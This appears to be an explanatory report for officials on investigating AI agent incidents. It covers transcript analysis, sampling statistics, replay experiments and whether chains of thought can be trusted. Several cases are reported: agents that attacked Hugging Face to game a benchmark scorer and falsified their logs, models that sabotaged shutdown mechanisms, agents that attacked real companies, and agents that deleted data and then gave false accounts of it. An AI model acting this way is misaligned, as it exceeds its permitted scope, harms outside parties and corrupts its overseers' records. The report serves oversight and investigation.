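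### Why did the agents attack?

Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the solutions. OpenAI's report likewise describes an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing the answers. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Their strongest evidence is that the agents already had the answers. By 9 July, two days before the break-in, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. They did not submit the codes, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts. They expected it to fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they looked for details of this check to get round it, and thought records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, might contain some.

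Hundreds of agents had attacked another company largely to get round such a check, but as far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had not set one up, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

Hugging Face could hardly have discovered from its logs what the agent was looking for. Records of other agents' attempts at a benchmark contain both solutions and clues about scoring, and an agent looking for either would have downloaded the same five datasets.

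The researchers' conclusion is less certain than it first appears. AI analysts labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or runs for about 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful to share. These findings all rely on the agents' reasoning text, which may not reflect what drives a model.

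The messages partly make up for that weakness. Agents told each other that they had the codes and could not use them, and they organised large projects to deceive the scorer. An investigator could reach much the same conclusion from these messages without reading the agents' private reasoning.

Hugging Face would have cancelled the same credentials under either account, but the best way to prevent a repeat depends on which one is right. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, moving them somewhere safer would remove the incentive. If the agents were trying to get round an imagined check, they would have kept looking elsewhere, and OpenAI would do better to remove the impossible tasks.

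When an official infers a motive from a list of actions, it helps to write down what else would have produced the same actions and to check what the system already had. If the system already had what it was supposedly trying to get, its actions probably had another purpose.

The reasoning text also showed that many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway, which action logs could not have revealed. One noted that the attack was out of scope and then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Clearer instructions may therefore not prevent a repeat.

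### Reading a thousand transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). No team could have read them in six days or even six months. The researchers combined several methods, each of which covers some of the others' weaknesses.

The simplest method was to search for a known piece of text. OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by looking for signs of particular steps in the attack. For the last visit, it searched for the name of the message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. A search is quick and others can repeat it, but it finds only text that somebody thought to look for. The agents also communicated in other places, and a search for the board's name would miss those messages.

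The team used GPT-5.6 Sol as a classifier to find behaviour that has no fixed wording. They gave it a description, such as "tries to warn a human", and had it go through every transcript in pieces short enough for it to read. For each piece, it listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The team ran twelve of these sweeps.

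Classifiers flag some cases wrongly and miss others. One sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anyone. Another sweep, for falsified entries, missed some that the researchers already knew about.

Such estimates also depend heavily on how the behaviour is defined. At least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent. An official who receives such a percentage should ask for the wording the classifier used.

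The third method was to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. During the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents behind the 15 that concerned Hugging Face. They found only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts it had supplied contained only about 30 per cent of the attack activity.

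That result led OpenAI to invite the team back and supply nearly all the relevant transcripts. The researchers discovered only then that some of the transcripts contained falsified entries. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers. They had previously taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

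The developer's selection can mislead even if the developer hid nothing. The trace worked because the team could check the transcripts against a separate record, the message board. Staff at the housing agency can do the same by picking 100 deletions at random from the database's log and looking for each one in the agent's transcript. If some are missing, either the transcript is incomplete or something else was also deleting files.

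To put the events in order, the team looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They used these as fixed points and estimated the times in between. When they tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them, half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. Stretches with many fixed points were overrepresented in the test, so officials should be careful with any claim about which agent acted first if it depends on a gap of minutes.

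Finally, the researchers themselves read many messages and selected passages of transcripts, mostly ones that an AI analyst had picked out. This catches a false claim about a passage but does little to reveal passages that the AI overlooked.

### How much does a clean sample prove?

If agency staff check their 100 random deletions and find every one in the transcript, they can conclude only that the transcript probably lacks no more than about 3 per cent of the deletions. That could still be 930 households.

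If a share *p* of all deletions were missing from the transcript, the chance of drawing *n* at random and finding none missing would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 3 per cent and *n* at 100, that is 0.97^100, or just under 5 per cent, and a larger share would make the chance lower still. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* checks without an error, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that limit down to one in a thousand, staff would have to check 3,000 deletions and find none missing.

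The rule holds only if staff pick the items at random and would recognise an error. Staff who check only the first 100 deletions of the night learn little about the rest. If an agent had falsified an entry well, a checker could count it as correct.

The same arithmetic applies to the report by Wijk and colleagues. On their last visit they tried to trace another 100 random messages. They matched 93 to the exact action that had sent them and six to a likely author, but could not trace one. (The rows of their table add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.) They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the messages. One failure in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7 per cent, so the sample alone only just supports "over 95 per cent".

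Some of their other findings rest on much smaller samples. They ran classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents knew that they were doing something unintended, and found no agent that mistook the attack for part of its task. Even with 30 transcripts, one agent in ten could have misunderstood without any appearing in the sample, which would be 70 of the 700 that joined the attack. The main finding still holds, because many agents clearly did know, but the evidence doesn't show that all of them did.

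Random samples are also a poor way to find rare events. If only three of 1,300 transcripts contained the crucial evidence, a random sample of 100 would miss all three almost four times out of five. Investigators therefore need to search for the few cases that matter most, as well as take random samples to estimate how common something is.

### When the analyst is also an AI

The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers admit that they often had to accept this work without checking it. They consider the analysts less reliable than a competent person with enough time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for a while. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

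GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, but the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

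An official who read only the summaries would get too mild a picture. Reading more summaries would not correct the error, because it runs in one direction. Wijk and colleagues think this error may have made the agents' reasoning look more charitable, and their teamwork more impressive, than they were.

Another drawback of using GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst was that agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule them out and doubt they would have caught them. Hugging Face had avoided this problem by luck, because the commercial filters had led it to use another developer's model. The researchers ran into the same filters, even inside OpenAI, until the company switched them off for the investigation.

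A public investigator can reduce the risk by using a model from a developer with no part in the incident, and by giving the same transcripts to a second model and comparing the results. The two models may agree because they made the same mistake, so a person should still read the original entries behind any finding that would change a decision.

Even so, the researchers say they could not have done an investigation of this size in the time they had without AI analysts. The alternative was to read a few dozen transcripts carefully and guess at the rest.

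### Missing and falsified entries

Even the final set of records had gaps. The agents' computers sometimes reset themselves and wiped recent activity, and some transcripts broke off early. From a sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a bit over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board, though the sample is also consistent with a figure as low as 86 per cent.

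Gaps of this size hardly affect the conclusion that hundreds of agents worked together. They matter more for claims that something never happened. The team saw no agent succeed in deleting messages, for example, but their copy of the message board dates from 20 July. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages fairly easily.

In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified entries, recording actions or results that differed from what had taken place. All the cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they had human investigators in mind, but such entries mislead an investigator just as easily. The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none, though they point out that good falsification would,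 by design, be hard to detect.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries that the researchers found in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both accounts could be true if graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report says that they do. The two reports came out on the same day, and the researchers had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

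An official's most useful protection is a record that the agent could not access. Officials can check what a transcript shows about an attack on Hugging Face against Hugging Face's platform logs. They can use the database's log at the housing agency in the same way, but staff should first check that the agent's administrator password did not also let it edit that log.

### When a public body holds the records

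The UK's AI Security Institute ran its cybersecurity test itself, so it did not have to ask anyone for transcripts when agents misbehaved.

It also knew the number of runs, so it could calculate how often agents had taken unauthorised actions. They did so in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, and with a sample of that size the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 14 per cent. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that calculation for the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face saw only the agents that attacked it, and Wijk and colleagues could say only that OpenAI had launched at least "tens of thousands" of agents, because the company withheld the exact figure. The 1,200 on the message board may have been 6 per cent of the total, or 1 per cent. An official who wants to know how likely a repeat is should ask for the number of runs in which nothing went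 wrong.

The researchers cite the institute's incident report as a sign that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If so, fixing one developer's models will not be enough.

Although the institute held the records, it was not a neutral investigator. It had decided how loosely to restrict the agents, so it was partly investigating its own decisions. A public body that runs such tests has good reason to let outsiders read its transcripts, as it would ask a developer to do.

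## What can be learned by testing the system from outside?

Records show what a system did on one occasion. Somebody has to run it again to find out what it would have done with different instructions or in different surroundings. This doesn't require the weights, but it isn't always possible. The outside researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

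### Replaying the night at the housing agency

Suppose staff at the housing agency suspect that the instruction to delete duplicates was too vague. They can test this in five steps.

1. They rebuild the night as closely as they can, with the same version of the model, the same harness, instructions and tools, and a copy of the database as it stood that evening. The copy has no connection to the live system.
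2. They define the harmful act before they see any results, for instance "deletes every copy of a household's file".
3. They run the agent many times. Software usually picks each word of a model's output partly by chance, so the same agent may delete the files in one run and spare them in the next.
4. They change one condition and run the agent as many times again. Here they add "always keep one copy of each household's file" to the instruction.
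5. They compare the two rates.

Say the agent deletes both copies in 12 of 50 runs with the original instruction and in 2 of 50 with the clearer one. The rates are 24 and 4 per cent, a difference of 20 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, so staff calculate a 95 per cent interval, a range that would contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

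With *p*₁ at 0.24, *p*₂ at 0.04 and *n* at 50, this gives 0.20 ± 0.13, or roughly 7 to 33 points.

The whole interval is above zero, so the minister can conclude that the wording affects how often the agent deletes files, at least in the rebuilt conditions. She can also say that the old wording probably caused the agent to delete files that night. If the measured rates are right, the clearer wording would have prevented about ten of the 12 deletions.

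She can't conclude that the new wording makes the agent safe. The agent deleted files in two of 50 runs, and at that rate of 4 per cent a night, it would have about a 71 per cent chance of deleting files at least once in 30 nights. The result is also consistent with a true rate of almost 14 per cent. She also can't call the wording the only cause, since the agent didn't delete the files in 38 of 50 runs with the old instruction. Taking out the second office's files might lower the rate just as much.

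If the agent had deleted nothing in any of the first 50 runs, staff should have suspected a problem with their copy of the database before concluding that the agent was not at fault. The copy may have lacked something that mattered on the night of the incident.

### Did AI models resist being shut down?

A dispute from 2025 shows how much a test's results can depend on the conditions chosen. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer whose files it could change. Partway through, a message warned it that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down",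 three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Critics objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish its task. Schlatter and colleagues replied with four clearer versions of the instructions, one of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Sabotage became less common, but a model called codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

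Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had built a similar environment. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, it reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of these conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clarified instruction: shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
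| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instruction, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The DeepMind team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, but it did not rule out such a drive.

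The two groups' percentages are not comparable. Schlatter and colleagues counted successful sabotage, while the DeepMind team counted anything other than immediate compliance, including attempts to hand in answers early or read the shutdown script. Gemini could therefore have a perfect record in one experiment and score 84 per cent in the other. The clarified instruction set the priority and also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, which was the action that triggered the shutdown. In some earlier runs the model had stopped, apparently as its way of complying, and this had counted as a failure. Some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may come from telling the model to keep requesting problems.

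The DeepMind team then tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the DeepMind prompts. A reader who commented on Schlatter and colleagues' post got better results by describing the task as a points game in which a shutdown notice changes what earns points. With that prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once. The reader had refined the wording on two of the models, so those results probably overstate how well it works. Still, they suggest that an instruction can be clear to people but work poorly on a model.

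People dispute the meaning of the results more than the results themselves. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the models may well have reasoned that staying on helps them finish the task, and that an explicit instruction outweighed this. If so, every new situation might need its own instruction. One of the researchers replied that pursuing a goal set by the user differs from having a goal that persists across tasks, and that this experiment gives little evidence of the latter.

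BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance would return under more pressure, even with clear instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that it would take much stronger evidence to show that AI systems are hard to shut down in a catastrophe. It predicts that an urgent request with good reasons would work better than Palisade's unexplained notice, but that conjecture would need testing.

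An agent that ignores a stop instruction even once in 100 runs needs a shutdown mechanism it can't edit. An official doesn't have to determine the agent's motive to reach this conclusion.

### Replaying real incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published replays of incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. In July, the company had said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It then restarted the models from points in the recorded transcripts, edited one piece of evidence and checked whether they still went ahead with the attack.

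One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In unmodified replays, it acted against the company's site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record that showed a real, long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 per cent. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in most of the runs where the model still acted, it only read data. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. This model's behaviour therefore depended on whether access was permitted, and telling it that the company was real would have been the wrong remedy.

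Evidence that the target was real changed what Claude Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. At one point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11 per cent of replays without such evidence and about 88 per cent with it, but it went ahead about as often in both cases. After these and other tests, Anthropic said its July claims about what its models believed had been too strong.

In the replays, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 at once 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three steps earlier. An official approving a new instruction for an agent that works all night should therefore ask whether anyone has tested the instruction late in a run.

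Good behaviour in a single run can also be luck. A third model had abandoned its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. An official who had seen only the original transcript might have thought the model had a reliable safeguard.

Restarting midway is quicker than repeating a run of ten hours or more, but the model's earlier misbehaviour is still in its input and may make it more likely to keep misbehaving. Staff at the agency could restart just before 02:14 to test a warning message, but they would have to start from the beginning of the night to test the original instruction.

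### Finding the right condition to change

Investigators often do not know which condition to vary. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that automates the search. The agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, proposes causes, and runs five to 15 tests with changed prompts. The main evaluations used 30 responses per test. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a small piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced that to one in 30.

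The causes can be phrases that seem innocuous. The method traced one model's willingness to help an employee secretly bypass safety review to an instruction in its system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". An investigation costs about $1 to $2, but most of the material was ordinary chat. Replaying an agent's work for a whole night would cost more. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured changes in behaviour more than the written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong.

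One cause can also hide the effect of another. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose main customer used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35 per cent, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several factors together. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only after the stronger factors had been removed.

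Staff who remove suspected causes one at a time may therefore wrongly rule out one that matters. Testing every combination soon requires a large number of runs. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, so testing each combination 50 times takes 1,600 runs.

Changing a condition gradually can also help. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that had to save a file but was blocked by many existing coding errors. In 13 per cent of runs, it bypassed the block without fixing them. As the researchers reduced the number of errors, it bypassed the block less often, which suggests that it was avoiding effort rather than misunderstanding the task. They found no sign that it hid the shortcut, but they could not rule out that their test for concealment was poor.

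The same post lists ten alarming behaviours, including the shutdown case, for which closer study found a more innocent explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list does not show how often alarms are false. *Model Incrimination* (2026), which studies six such test environments, notes that there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about a model's motives. It relies on agreement between independent experiments, and an official can ask for such agreement before accepting a claim about why a system acted as it did.

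### When the replay differs from the incident

Developers update and withdraw models, and tests of a newer version can't replace tests of the one that caused the harm. Anthropic replayed an incident with several models, starting from the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its attack. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of replays, and the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. When replayed from the transcript of another incident, Opus 5 almost never held back. An official who tested only the current model could be falsely reassured or falsely alarmed, depending on the incident.

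The agent's surroundings may be just as hard to recover. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a replay needs at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files, and even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services. Investigators can have another language model invent the services' replies, as Anthropic did in its longer replays, but the invented replies may differ from the real ones in ways that affect the result. This is less of a problem for the housing agency, because its agent used only the agency's own database.

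### When the model recognises a test

It is no longer safe to assume that outside tests reflect how a system would behave in practice, because models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued in 2024 that such tests are guaranteed to reflect behaviour in practice.

A model may behave better or worse in a test than in real use. According to the DeepMind team, in runs where Gemini did not comply with the shutdown notice at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of those without a warning and 89 per cent of the smaller number with one. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and two newer models in about a third. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was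 simulated, so they could behave better on a real network.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model that notices something artificial and one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. In their fundraising experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't detect suspicions the model didn't write down.

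The housing agency can make its replay hard to tell from an ordinary night by using the real files, the usual schedule and the usual names. If staff call the copied database "spare", they change the test, because an agent might delete files from a spare database that it would leave alone in a live one.

### Behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs

Suppose the agent deletes the files on one night in a thousand. The chance of seeing this at least once is about 5 per cent with 50 runs and 63 per cent with 1,000. Staff would need about 3,000 runs to reach 95 per cent, as the rule of three implies.

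Comparing two instructions takes far more runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new instruction had halved the rate, staff would need about 47,000 runs with each instruction. Even an event this rare may be too common to ignore. An agency running the agent every night would expect to see it about once in three years, but 300 agencies doing the same would together see it about twice a week.

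Staff can save time by starting test runs at the dangerous moment. If the agent meets an ambiguous set of duplicates on one night in 100, and deletes both copies in one in ten of those cases, it deletes both copies on one night in 1,000 overall. Fifty runs that start with the ambiguous files are enough for a rough estimate of how often the agent deletes both copies when it meets them. Staff need records of ordinary nights to estimate how often it meets them. This method works only when staff already know which moment is dangerous, so it is more useful for studying an incident that has happened than for predicting a new one.

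### Is outside access enough?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues pointed out the limits of outside tests and argued that auditors need a model's weights to mount stronger attacks, apply interpretability methods and retrain the model slightly to bring out hidden abilities.

Later work has weakened part of that argument, at least for explaining behaviour already observed. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI analyst a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve on the predictions it made from the transcript alone. In earlier studies, similar tools had helped investigators find unusual behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Behaviour that arises naturally may leave less obvious traces.

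The experiment does not refute Casper and colleagues, because it covered neither attacks nor retraining and used only questions that a changed prompt could answer. Changing the prompt cannot establish whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour. Even so, Anthropic had complete access and still did not learn from its audits before release how its models would behave in these incidents.

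Calling the most informative replays "outside" tests can also be misleading. Anthropic's replays didn't require looking inside the model, but they did require the exact model version, the complete transcripts, the ability to insert text midway through a run, and a model without the usual safety filters. A member of the public using the same company's chatbot has none of these. If a developer offers an official "outside access", she should find out whether it would let her restart the system from the middle of the incident.

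## Can the system's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

A replay takes days to prepare and the minister has until noon, so staff will be tempted to put the agent's own account, which is available at once, in her briefing. "The agent's reasoning" can refer to three different texts, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

### Three texts about one deletion

The raw chain of thought is the text the model wrote during the night, before it issued the deletion command. At the agency, it might include the line "31,000 pairs match, instruction says delete duplicates, so delete all matching files". A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, including the model's earlier reasoning. The chain of thought therefore helped produce the command, although other things may have influenced it too.

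Several developers show customers a summary instead of this text, usually written by a second model. For the same moment, the summary might read "Removing duplicate records as instructed". This is accurate, but it leaves out "all matching files", the words that would have shown staff what went wrong.

A model writes its explanation of an earlier action only when someone asks for it. When a technician types "Why did you delete the files?" at nine on Wednesday, the model processes the question, along with whatever the harness has kept of the night's transcript, and writes a reply. The activations from 02:14 are gone, and some harnesses will also have discarded the chain of thought. The reply is therefore a guess based on what remains of the transcript, though it may be a good one, because the same weights would probably handle the same files in a similar way.

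### Answers given after the event

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze on changes. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent as saying it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". Nobody could check whether anything like panic had occurred inside the model, but another of the agent's statements proved false. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that restoring the earlier data would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. An agency that believed such a statement might not try to restore its backups.

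A month later, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that when users asked why, Grok said it had been suspended for accusing Israel and the US of genocide in Gaza. BOOM collected other answers, in which Grok blamed replies that people had seen as antisemitic (in English), blamed statistics on homicide and race (in French), and suggested software bugs or mass complaints (in Portuguese). NDTV quoted a further message in which Grok denied that it had been suspended.

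Elon Musk, who owns both companies, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason for it. His account is not proof either, because he had an interest in playing it down and there was no official explanation. But he was probably right about Grok. Unless somebody had put the reason into its input, Grok could only produce plausible reasons, and these changed with the language and wording of the question.

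Staff can quickly test a model's account of its reasoning by asking it the same question in several separate sessions and comparing the answers. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but agreement proves little because a model can invent the same plausible explanation every time.

A system can also give a false answer when the transcript contains the true one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship model, describes a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI systems. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. When answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, so an agent's denial is weak evidence that nothing happened.

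It is unclear whether a model trained to be candid could reliably report its own internal state, but there is some evidence that models have self-knowledge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. A model might learn this about its abilities from experience with similar questions, but knowing what influenced a particular answer is harder.

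In another study that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers gave the model DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. Such a large difference suggests that the model was not simply reporting what had influenced it.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

Many researchers treat the chain of thought (CoT) as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

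In 2025 Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A or a hidden label that lists A as correct. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail does not make an explanation more reliable.

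These figures are now out of date, and they vary widely between models. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from about 40 to about 90 per cent. The rates also depend on the counting method, as three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also compared the reasoning with the answer that users see. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but a keyword search cannot rule out that some answers omit the hint simply because they are short. Either way, an official who has only the answer will miss many influences that the reasoning text would have shown.

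The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped in the question, and justify each answer differently. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

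### The case for chains of thought as evidence

The hint experiments have a weakness that favours the sceptics. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. An agent that breaks into a company over several days has much more to work out, and so more need to write its reasoning down.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and research groups, explains why a model's written reasoning matters. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model writes the next token. Information cannot travel back to an earlier layer. If a task needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it again. The text therefore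 serves as working memory, and a long plan must pass through it.

METR repeated Anthropic's test with this argument in mind. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that models could not solve or guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue hid the answer in a sum that required counting the letters of a Latin phrase. *METR's CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reports 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. The chain of thought plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of those runs.

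METR then gave a second model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and asked it whether the first model had used a clue. The second model correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that had not. It did nearly as well on easy clues that the first model had not acknowledged using, so an incomplete chain of thought can still reveal that a clue was used.

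An official should still be careful with such a detector when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue. The detector would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 376 runs that didn't use one, so only about one flag in five would be correct. METR's experiment also used models from 2025 and an unnatural prompt that made them use the clues.

Researchers at OpenAI draw a similar distinction between complete and useful explanations. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain of thought monitorable if a reader can use it to predict some property of the agent's behaviour. The paper gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is not fully faithful, but anyone who knows that fact can follow it. Monitorability is often the more practical standard for an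 official, who seldom needs every step but does need to know whether the agent recognised that it was deleting original files.

A chain of thought is most valuable when compared with the agent's actions. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in OpenAI's system card, Astra often asked for permission before attacking a target outside its task, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The tool log would show a request, a reply and an attack, which looks like an honest misunderstanding. In some runs, however, Astra identified the reply as automated in its raw chain of thought.

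Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be incomplete. A model might write down harmless-looking reasoning while the rest stays in its activations, and some dangerous acts need little reasoning. The housing agency's case may be one of these, since issuing one deletion command is not difficult. The agent's transcript could therefore omit the decision that mattered most.

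Text in a model's reasoning may not have caused what the model did, as Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 suggested. Similarly, Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and the AI Security Institute does not yet know how much this influenced the model's behaviour.

### Why grading the reasoning matters

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader, often another model, scores each attempt. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the result, the chain of thought can contain whatever helps the model reach it.

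Suppose a grader also reads the agent's reasoning and lowers the score when the agent writes "these may be originals, but deleting them will clear the list". Training may then teach the agent to stop deleting originals, or to keep deleting them without writing that sentence, which would leave the developer with the same fault and no warning of it. OpenAI has shown in earlier experiments that the second outcome can happen, and its policy is not to grade chains of thought.

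In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the released models affected, which include GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

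Redwood Research saw an early draft and published an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have added. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the training runs in question.

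The review also describes damage that OpenAI's tests could miss. Suppose the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the affected runs, and the grader had marked down only those. Training could have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would have stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that grading had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3 per cent. The amount of training matters here, but OpenAI treats it as a commercial secret.

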